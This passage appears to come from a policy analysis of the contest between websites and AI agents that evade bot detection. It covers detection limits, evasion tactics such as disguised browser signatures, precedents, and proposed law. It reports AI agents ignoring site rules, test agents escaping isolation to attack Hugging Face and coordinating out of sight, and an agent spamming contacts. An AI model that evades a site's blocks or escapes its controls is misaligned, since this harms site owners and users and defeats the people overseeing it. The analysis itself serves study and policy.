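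The Jury responds by setting a stricter threshold than it would for honest applicants. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shop sells concert tickets only to accounts with at least five past orders. Each order costs a reseller $4, and access is worth $30 to the reseller. A reseller with a new account pays $20 and gets in. If the shop requires eight orders, the cost rises to $32 and the reseller stays out. But the shop also refuses genuine customers with five, six or seven orders, unless they buy things they don't need.

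Hardt and colleagues proved that the Jury can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule for some kinds of cost, including when each trait has a price, as books do. For costs in general, even a good approximation can be too hard to compute. On spam-review data from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier when there was just a small amount of gaming, even with rough estimates of the spammers' costs.

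According to both models, a detector should rely on traits that an evader can't give up without defeating its own purpose. A spam message with a link to malicious software is useless without the link, so the link is a good trait to look for. Ticket resellers have a comparable weakness because they have to buy many tickets. A personal shopping agent lacks this weakness because it loses little by giving up its odd typing and pointer movements, and the one thing it must do is place an order, which human customers also do.

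### The limit on detection

If an agent behaves enough like a human, no detector can identify it reliably, however well the platform anticipates its evasion tactics. How reliable a detector can be depends on the total variation distance between agent and human behaviour. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines this distance as the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap.

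Any detector amounts to a list of behaviours that it flags. Let *t* be the share of agents whose behaviour is on the list, *f* the share of people whose behaviour is on it, and *d* the total variation distance. The gap *t* − *f* is one of the gaps in the definition, so it can't be larger than the largest one. Therefore

*t* ≤ *f* + *d*

If the distance is 0.05, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate can catch at most 6% of agents. On the earlier example site, with 10,000 agent sessions and 990,000 human ones, it would flag at most 600 agent sessions along with 9,900 human ones.

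A real detector may do much worse than the ceiling. Suppose a shop can observe only which of three ways a visitor uses the site:

| Behaviour in a session | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the pointer throughout | 80% | 75% |
| Relies on the keyboard | 15% | 17% |
| Pastes all text | 5% | 8% |

Flagging everyone in the last two rows would flag 25% of agents and 20% of people. No other choice gives a wider gap, so the distance here is 0.05. But no shop would flag a fifth of its customers. To flag only 1% of them, it could flag a random fifth of the visitors who paste all their text, which would catch 1.6% of agents.

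Linking an account's sessions raises the ceiling. A distance of 0.05 means that agent sessions can be paired with human sessions so that 95% of the pairs are identical. If an account has 20 independent sessions, the chance that all 20 pairs are identical is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. No detector can tell the agent's account from the human's in those cases, so the distance between whole accounts is at most 64%. Adding the 1% of human accounts that the shop is willing to flag by mistake gives a ceiling of about 65%. With 50 sessions, the ceiling would be 93%. If the distance per session were 0.01, 50 sessions would raise it to only 40%.

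These are upper bounds, not forecasts. In the three-behaviour example, a shop that counted how often each account pasted all its text over 20 sessions would catch only about 5% of agents at the same false-positive rate, which is three times as many as before but far below 65%.

The same argument appeared earlier in a debate over detecting AI-written text. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) showed that a detector's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random AI-written text higher than a random human one, is at most 1/2 + *d* − *d*²/2, where *d* is the total variation distance between AI and human text. When *d* is 0.05, the limit is about 55%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In their experiments, the estimated distance shrank as language models improved. They noted that a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text, can keep the distance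 large. Signed requests similarly keep an agent distinguishable from human visitors, if the developer chooses to sign them.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) argued that this conclusion was too pessimistic for many practical purposes. A detector can combine many samples from the same source. If the two sources differ at all, the distance between collections of their samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow.

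Accounts let a platform link a customer's visits and compare each new session with earlier ones. Without an account, a shop may not know that 20 visits came from the same customer, and an evader can start afresh each time. The comparison with earlier visits can help because someone who has always typed slowly and browsed for half an hour may differ far more from their agent than people in general differ from agents. It fails if the customer has used an agent from the beginning, or if the agent has learned to copy its owner. Because one person's visits resemble each other, 20 sessions usually provide less information than 20 independent ones would.

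Commercial agents were still far from this limit in early 2026. If a detector catches 95% of agents while flagging 1% of people, the distance is at least 0.94, and several of the experiments implied a similar bound. But those agents weren't designed to evade detection, so the tests don't show how small a determined developer could make the distance.

### What helps each side

Evaders' biggest advantage is that a failed attempt does them little harm. An agent that a site refuses can usually try again, and the developer learns something from each refusal. Once one version works, the developer can send it to every user. A platform has to be more careful with its own updates, because a bad one turns away customers. It needs thousands of human sessions to check for false positives, while a developer can release a disguise after trying it a few times.

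A platform can hide its rules so that developers don't know what to change. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from who gets accepted. Lowd and Meek showed in *Adversarial Learning* that an attacker can efficiently learn enough about a simple class of hidden filters to get past them, and demonstrated this on spam filters. Modern detectors are more complicated, and platforms change them often, so secrecy probably still delays evasion for some time. It also makes it harder for customers to find out why a shop turned them away.

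Delay makes secrecy more effective. If a shop refuses an agent immediately, the developer knows which visit went wrong and roughly when. If the shop instead limits the account two weeks later, the agent will have made many visits by then, perhaps with several versions of the software, and any of them could be the cause. Delay would also interfere with reinforcement learning on live sites, because a training run that scores an order as a success at checkout would strengthen behaviour that later gets the account limited. The developer could wait for the final outcome before scoring the order, but training would then be much slower. The shop has to tolerate the agents it has detected during the delay, so this approach suits a shop worried about lost advertising better than one whose tickets sell out in minutes.

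Linking visits by account helps only if new accounts are expensive. A reseller that can open 20 accounts for a few cents will spread its sessions among them, and the shop will again have to judge each visit almost in isolation. Requiring a verified phone number or payment card makes this harder. But the user of a personal agent wants to keep a single account with its saved addresses and order history. Linking should therefore work fairly well at recognising personal agents, although acting on it means penalising a paying customer.

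AI also makes the defender's work easier. A platform can use models to run each new version of a commercial agent through its site, invent likely disguises and retrain its detector on the results. That would let it respond sooner to each update. But AI can't produce more genuine human sessions, and retraining can't help a detector tell agents from people by behaviours that have become the same.

An agent that evades blocks by closely copying people also loses some of its advantage. A reseller's agent that types at human speed may be too slow to get tickets, and one that makes no more purchases than a person does earns little. Such agents are less of a problem for the shop even if they get in. The user of a personal agent loses much less, since someone doing something else may not care whether an order takes one minute or ten. Amazon's advertisers would still lose their audience, because the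 user would not see the ads.

### Restraint built into the agent

Detection matters less if an agent stops when a site refuses it, and developers can build agents that do. They could require the agent to hand every CAPTCHA to its user, which would at least show that a person was present, though the agent could carry on alone afterwards. They could also require it to report a block instead of looking for a way around it, and score such reports as good outcomes in training.

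In *ScrapeBench*, Claude and Gemini usually refrained once the prompt contained the site's rules and a legal warning. A developer could therefore improve compliance by having ordinary software fetch a site's rules and show them to the model before it acts. Qwen mostly ignored the same prompt, so the choice of model matters too.

Microsoft proposed a broader commitment on 14 September 2026, when it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own MAI models. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that these models would have to stay within the bounds their operators set, and that any agents they delegate to would need limits at least as strict. According to *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026), a model must fail at its task if success would meaningfully violate the code, whereas a training score that counts only completed orders would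 reward it for succeeding anyway.

But the clause protects Microsoft's rules, not those of websites. The code ranks above the policies of the operator (the company that builds a product on the model), which rank above the user's preferences. Hennis reports that web content has no authority by default. This is a sensible defence against prompt injection, but read literally, it also means that a "no AI agents" notice doesn't bind the model unless the operator tells it to respect such notices. The draft forbids helping with cyberattacks, including through evasion techniques, but it is doubtful that this covers a shopper's agent evading a shop's filter.

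A developer could resolve this by letting web content restrict what an agent does but never expand it. The agent would then obey a site's request to stop, but not a request to buy something or reveal a password. An attacker might plant a false refusal in a product review, though the worst likely result would be an abandoned purchase. To limit this, the agent should give more weight to robots.txt or a block page, which the site's owner normally controls.

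Microsoft was also not yet training models on its draft, Hennis notes. The company released the draft for six weeks of public consultation and intends a revised version, due towards the end of 2026, to guide development from 2027. That version would not cover other companies' models merely because Microsoft hosts them.

No such code binds a developer who wants to evade blocks. That developer can choose a less restrained model or retrain an open one, as the CAPTCHA researchers did. It may not need to, because ordinary software around the model can handle much of the disguise. Comet's browser sends Chrome's user-agent string however the model inside was trained to behave. If an update gets the browser past a barrier before the page loads, the model never receives the site's refusal and so can't comply with it.

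Developers also lose business when they restrain their agents. If one agent stops at Amazon's block and a rival completes the order, some customers will switch to the rival. A developer is more likely to keep restraining its agent if sites admit agents that respect their rules, or if the rival faces a real risk of losing its users' accounts.

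## What the cases have in common and where they differ

A developer deciding whether to restrain its agent has to guess how the contest with platforms will end. It can get some guidance from seven older contests. In the table, "evader" means whoever tried to get past the platform. In the bank data case, the evader is the aggregator during the years when it logged in with customers' passwords.

| | Spam | Ad blocking | Scraping | CAPTCHAs | Beeper Mini | Game cheats | Bank data |
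|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the client | Spammer | User | Scraper | Evader | User, but Apple checks for a genuine device | Player, but anti-cheat software often has more privileges | Aggregator |
| Account needed | No | Rarely | Rarely | Often the thing sought | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cost of an attempt | 0.008 cents | Almost nothing | Up to 2.25 cents a page | 0.01–0.5 cents | A share of a Mac or old iPhone | $10–240 a month | Small |
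| Value of a success | About $49 a sale | A page without ads | Low per page, high in bulk | Under a cent (email account) to many dollars (scarce ticket) | iMessage on Android | Unfair wins | A working budgeting app |
| Harm from false positives | Small, since recipients can recover mail | Lost readers | Lost readers, researchers and archives | Delay for most people, exclusion for some | Small until Apple barred some Macs | Honest players locked out | Broken apps and angry customers |
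| Whose side the user takes | Platform's | Evader's | Mostly neither | Mostly neither | Evader's | Mostly the platform's | Evader's |
| Chokepoints | Email providers, sellers' banks | Browser makers | Proxy networks, search engines | Few | Apple's device registration | Operating system, hardware | The bank's login |
| Legal exposure | Criminal, but hard to enforce | Low so far | Mixed, higher behind a login | Depends on the purpose | Untested | High for sellers | Low, and EU law protects access |
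| Result | Constant sending, little of it seen | Coexistence, some paid exceptions | Leaks, some licences | A small charge for entry | Apple won | Cheating at a higher price | Mostly agreed access |

A few large email providers keep almost all spam out of their users' view. Ad blockers and publishers coexist and bargain over which ads get through. Determined evaders still get past defenses against scraping and CAPTCHAs, but those defenses make some uses too expensive to be worthwhile. Apple defeated Beeper Mini because Apple controlled the identity of the device. Banks now mostly give aggregators licensed access. Game cheats fall between Beeper Mini and scraping, because game companies have unusual control over players' computers but cheats stay on sale.

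### What separates the outcomes

The cost of an attempt explains little about whether it gets through. A spam message costs less to send than almost any other attempt in the table, yet a Gmail user rarely sees one. Cost and value together determine whether evaders keep trying.

Which side users support explains more. People who dislike spam report it, and most players put up with anti-cheat software. But users supported ad blockers, Beeper and the bank aggregators, and these ended up in very different positions.

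Those three differ in how easily the evader could replace whatever the platform checked. A publisher looks for signs of a blocker, which the blocker's developer can easily alter. A bank checked a password, which the customer could give to any number of apps. Apple checked for data from a real device, and one Mac's data could safely serve only 10–20 people. The same pattern appears elsewhere in the table. Scrapers can rent another home address and spammers can buy another CAPTCHA solution, so those checks only add to their costs. Losing a merchant account hurt a pill seller more because replacing it took days or weeks.

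Scarcity doesn't fully explain why the banks gave aggregators official access even though the banks controlled the login. Their blocks affected their own customers, who complained, and a regulator took the customers' side. Apple's blocks mostly affected Android users. When Apple barred some of its own customers' Macs, it soon reversed the bans. A platform seems more willing to make a deal when its blocks affect users it wants to keep.

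Legal exposure does the least to explain why the outcomes differ. Cheat sellers kept trading after Bungie's lawsuits, while Eyeo has mostly won in court. Banking allows a fairly clean comparison, because aggregators in both Europe and the United States started with customers' passwords and later moved to official connections. The law mainly affected the price, since basic access is free in the EU but JPMorgan charges for it.

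Game cheats fit this explanation badly. Game companies control player accounts, run privileged software on players' machines, and have the support of honest players and the law, but cheats survive because some players will pay for them every month. Scraping also fits badly, because it belongs in two groups at once. Large AI companies buy some licences, while small scrapers rent IP addresses to get around blocks. The kind of evader may therefore matter as much as the kind of contest.

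### Predictions for four kinds of agent

The precedents suggest that a large company that needs other businesses' cooperation will negotiate before it disguises its agent. It will probably gain access where the platform profits from the agent's visits, and have trouble where the agent removes something the platform sells, such as advertising.

Meta's behaviour fits the pattern so far, since it protested when Amazon blocked Muse and is promoting a shared protocol. Other companies have been more welcoming than Amazon. Open Banker's *Who Does the Agent Work For?* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Starbucks, Lowe's, Wyndham Hotels, Little Caesars and Zillow built a presence inside ChatGPT in spring 2026. *Ninth Circuit frees Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon's hacking claim* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google has started to pay publishers for AI uses of their work. OpenAI fits less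 well because, although it is large and easy to sue, it withdrew its promise that ChatGPT's fetcher would obey robots.txt.

Amazon may keep other companies' agents out for a long time. Mobile Dev Memo's *Agentic commerce is a mirage* asks what incentive it has to let them buy its products. One possible incentive is that shoppers increasingly start their searches elsewhere. In a February 2026 survey by the research firm Forrester, 71% of American adults online had searched for products on Google in the past month, against 54% on Amazon. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* treats the two companies as allies, but TechSpot reports that Amazon plans to block OpenAI's agents too, so a partnership in one part of the business evidently doesn't guarantee access to the store.

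A start-up has more reason to evade blocks, because its product is much less useful if a large shop refuses it access. If its agent runs on the user's machine and the courts allow it, the agent should persist as ad blockers have. It could end like Beeper if the platform finds something scarce to check or the courts later rule against it.

Comet has persisted, but Amazon is trying to change the legal position. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon's amended complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the contradiction concerns how Comet reaches the store, and Amazon can prove it, Perplexity may lose the argument it won on. Perplexity also can't easily bargain as Eyeo did, because Amazon could presumably reach most of Comet's users without it, whereas advertisers had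 no other way to reach Adblock Plus's huge audience.

An open-source agent that people run themselves has no single developer for platforms to sue or sign a contract with, so platforms would have to act against users' accounts. Even then, a determined minority would probably keep using the agent. The closest precedent is uBlock Origin, which stayed out of Eyeo's settlement and kept tens of millions of users.

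Something like this has begun with OpenClaw. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nikita Bier, X's head of product, threatened to ban anyone experimenting with such automation. In February 2026, two suppliers of OpenClaw's AI models, Google and Anthropic, also banned people who ran it on flat-rate subscriptions, according to PCWorld's *What's behind the OpenClaw ban wave* (2026).

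Google was protecting its own service, not the websites that OpenClaw visits. According to VentureBeat, it complained that these users consumed so much of its models' capacity that other customers suffered. Still, agents need a model, so the bans revealed a point of control that ad blockers never had. That control is weak, since PCWorld notes that a banned user can open another account, and someone with a freely downloadable model doesn't need an account at all. The bans were also blunt, as some paying customers said they had lost their wider Google accounts.

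A criminal's agent should keep trying while *p* × *V* > *c*, and has no reason to identify itself truthfully, so a platform's best defences are probably payment and account controls. The law firm Freshfields (2026) describes card networks' plans to give an agent a single-purpose token, with a spending limit that the customer sets, instead of the customer's card details. If the limit is $60, a thief who hijacks the agent can take at most $60, so *V* falls even if *p* doesn't.

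The software that posed as AI agents while testing stolen passwords fits part of this prediction. It claimed to be an agent instead of a person, as one would expect if sites start to welcome agents. But testing passwords doesn't require an AI model, so the episode is weak evidence of what criminals will do with real agents.

An event in July 2026 complicates all four predictions. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cites a follow-up investigation that found that about 700 agents carried out the attack and more than 1,200 used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate it. These agents belonged to a large company but behaved like a criminal's, so sorting agents by owner works only as long as the owner controls what they do.

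### Whether these are the right precedents

The seven cases are all disputes that people noticed, and they leave out quiet arrangements such as the one between websites and search engines. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reports Cloudflare data from mid-2025 in which Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for each visitor it sent back, while OpenAI's crawler fetched 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000. Nearly seven times as many websites blocked AI crawlers as blocked traditional search crawlers.

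These crawlers all copy pages, so what the site gets in return may matter more than anything in the table. In that respect, a shopping agent looks more like a search engine than an AI crawler, because it may bring an order. That is a reason to let it in, at least for shops that don't depend on showing customers ads.

Seven cases are also too few to test eight variables properly. Suppose each variable were a yes-or-no answer decided by a coin toss for each case. The chance that at least one of the eight would perfectly separate the cases the platform won from those it didn't is 1 − (1 − 2/2<sup>7</sup>)<sup>8</sup>, or about 12%. The chance is higher when variables can be combined, as scarcity and the harm to customers were above. The explanation based on those two is plausible, but it was fitted to the same cases it explains.

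Pop-up ads are not in the table, but they provide a small test of it. Plagiarism Today's *Agentic Browsers Could Ruin the Open Internet* (2025) recounts that sites got round the early pop-up blockers, and that pop-ups that opened a new window largely disappeared only after the major browsers began blocking them in the early 2000s. Sites moved their pop-ups inside the page. This outcome differs from the coexistence that the table would predict, since users controlled the client and needed no account, as with ad blocking. Evidently, a few gatekeepers can decide a contest in favor of users as well as platforms.

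People who argue about AI agents choose precedents that suit their side. TechRadar's *The AI industry is about to relearn every lesson* describes the end of the ad-blocking wars as "a treaty, not a victory" and applies the lesson to ads in chatbots. Its author leads communications for ad blockers at Eyeo, which earns money under that treaty. Pattison and colleagues compare agents to ad blockers and screen readers, which also change how someone receives a page. They argue that lost advertising revenue is probably not a good enough reason to block either.

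Amazon prefers to compare Comet to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which it says respect a restaurant's or airline's decision whether to take part. That comparison fits a company that takes an order in its own app and passes it on, but Comet's customers buy directly from Amazon in their own accounts. Comparing Comet to an ad blocker, however, is too favorable to Comet, because an ad blocker doesn't spend money or write product reviews. The ad blocker comparison is strongest as an argument about advertising, but Pattison and colleagues also use it against the claim that platforms may decide how people reach their content.

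Plagiarism Today points out that, unlike in the earlier disputes, the same companies are now often on both sides. Amazon keeps other companies' agents out of its store while offering agents that shop elsewhere, a feature that Forrester also describes. Amazon and Google could therefore trade access to each other's sites. A start-up without a popular site would have nothing comparable to offer, so a settlement between large companies might leave it worse off than it is now.

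### More general agents and better defences

Agents may also be too different from earlier tools for these precedents to apply. Pattison and colleagues argue that older bots were fairly simple programs that did one job, while agents exercise judgement, remember context and adapt their strategies. ORF Middle East, a think tank, also writes that AI crawlers can behave differently from earlier bots.

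In the CAPTCHA and scraping cases, platforms gained time by making specialised tools obsolete. The comparison is weaker for general agents, which can often cope with a new puzzle or a redesigned page without anyone rewriting their code. Defences that rely on frequent changes will probably work less well than they used to.

A model's generality helps an agent much less when a block depends on something scarce. However capable the model is, reasoning can't get it a second Mac or an account with ten years of orders. Beeper's customers had to use Apple's servers to reach friends on iMessage, but an agent looking for a lamp can buy it from another shop. That option makes evading any one shop's block less valuable, although it helps less when the customer wants something that only one platform sells.

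Platforms can use AI too, but Schneier on Security's *The Commercial Speech Arms Race* explains why this may not give them the advantage. Automated detection gives defenders economies of scale, but attackers can use the same economies. Attackers can also turn the detector against someone else. When Google began shutting down advertisers who clicked on their own ads to earn money, people built bots to click on competitors' ads so that Google would punish them instead. Someone could likewise send abusive traffic under a rival agent's name. A site that checks signatures could reject such traffic, but one that relies on names or typical behaviour might ban the wrong agent.

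### How a new law could change the payoffs

In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would let people delegate their access to large platforms to an AI agent. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains that platforms would have to provide a working interface for these agents on fair and nondiscriminatory terms. The agents' providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. A platform could still revoke an agent's access in appropriate cases, but would have to report this to the FTC. The bill was before a Senate committee when the firm wrote.

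The bill would raise a registered agent's chance of admission, *a*, to nearly one, so its developer would usually do better to identify it than to hide it. Meta would gain a right of access for Muse but could not use what it learned for advertising, its main business. A start-up like Perplexity would get an official means of access. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill doesn't address agents that operate the user's own browser, so Comet's present design would remain in dispute.

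Open-source agents could fare worst. According to a summary of the June draft from Senator Mark Warner's office (2026), only agents registered with the FTC could act on large platforms. The bill assumes that a company supplies the agent, and it is hard to see how someone running modified software at home would register it. The law would then help platforms exclude these agents, which have no company behind them to bargain with.

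Existing US law gives developers little leverage. Pattison and colleagues note that the Supreme Court's *Trinko* decision recognised no general duty to help competitors, so a platform can usually defend a refusal as a business decision. As a smaller step, they suggest that the FTC treat secret blocking as deceptive when it affects which services people pay for. This wouldn't give agents access to any site, but customers could at least find out why their agents had failed.

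### Access and conduct

A block can keep an agent off one site, but it doesn't control what the agent does on sites that admit it. In early 2026 Chris Boyd, a software engineer, gave OpenClaw access to iMessage. The agent sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). The device checks that defeated Beeper Mini didn't stop these messages, presumably because they came from a genuine Apple device whose owner had given the agent access.

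When one site blocks an agent, the harm may just move to other sites. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent's users divide their orders equally among ten shops and the agent makes harmful mistakes at the same rate at each. If one shop blocks the agent, mistakes fall by at most 10%, and don't fall at all if users send those orders to the other nine. The block would then protect the shop, which may be all it wanted, but not the agent's users.

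Even an agent that identifies itself honestly can cause trouble. Pattison and colleagues describe TomWikiAssist, an agent built on Claude that began editing Wikipedia and creating new articles in March 2026. When volunteers flagged it, it said it was an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. Its honesty made the ban easier, but the volunteers still had to review its edits, and hundreds of equally honest agents could overwhelm them.

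Some of the older arrangements already regulate conduct. Google requires bulk email senders to keep spam complaints below a set rate, even when every message carries a valid signature. A bank's token can let an app read balances but not move money, and Activision punishes play that no human could manage. These rules generally depend on a lasting account or identity, because a penalty has little effect on a visitor who can return under a new name.

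Financial Data Exchange (2026), a standards body for bank data, lists seven problems that AI agents create. One is whether agents use an official "front door" or scrape with customers' passwords. Most of the others would remain even if every agent used the front door. They include how to record a customer's consent when the agent's purpose changes, and whether the agent may act or only read.

Warner's bill deals with some of this. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that agents would have to follow the user's instructions, avoid self-dealing and keep records that an auditor could check. But the bill doesn't determine who bears the loss when an admitted agent makes a mistake. For example, if a customer asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books a far more expensive room than they expected, the loss could fall on the customer, the hotel or the developer.

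Strict control of access can make agents' conduct harder to control. Akoya (2026), which sells official bank data connections, argues that an agent without such a connection may fall back on the customer's password and log in thousands of times a month. Akoya profits if banks believe this, but data aggregators used customers' passwords in much the same way before banks built APIs. For this reason, an analyst quoted in American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* wants banks to extend the system they built for aggregators to AI agents. A read-only token would prevent an agent from emptying an account, which it might be able to do with the customer's password. A bank that refuses to give agents tokens therefore has to be confident that it can detect them logging in with passwords.
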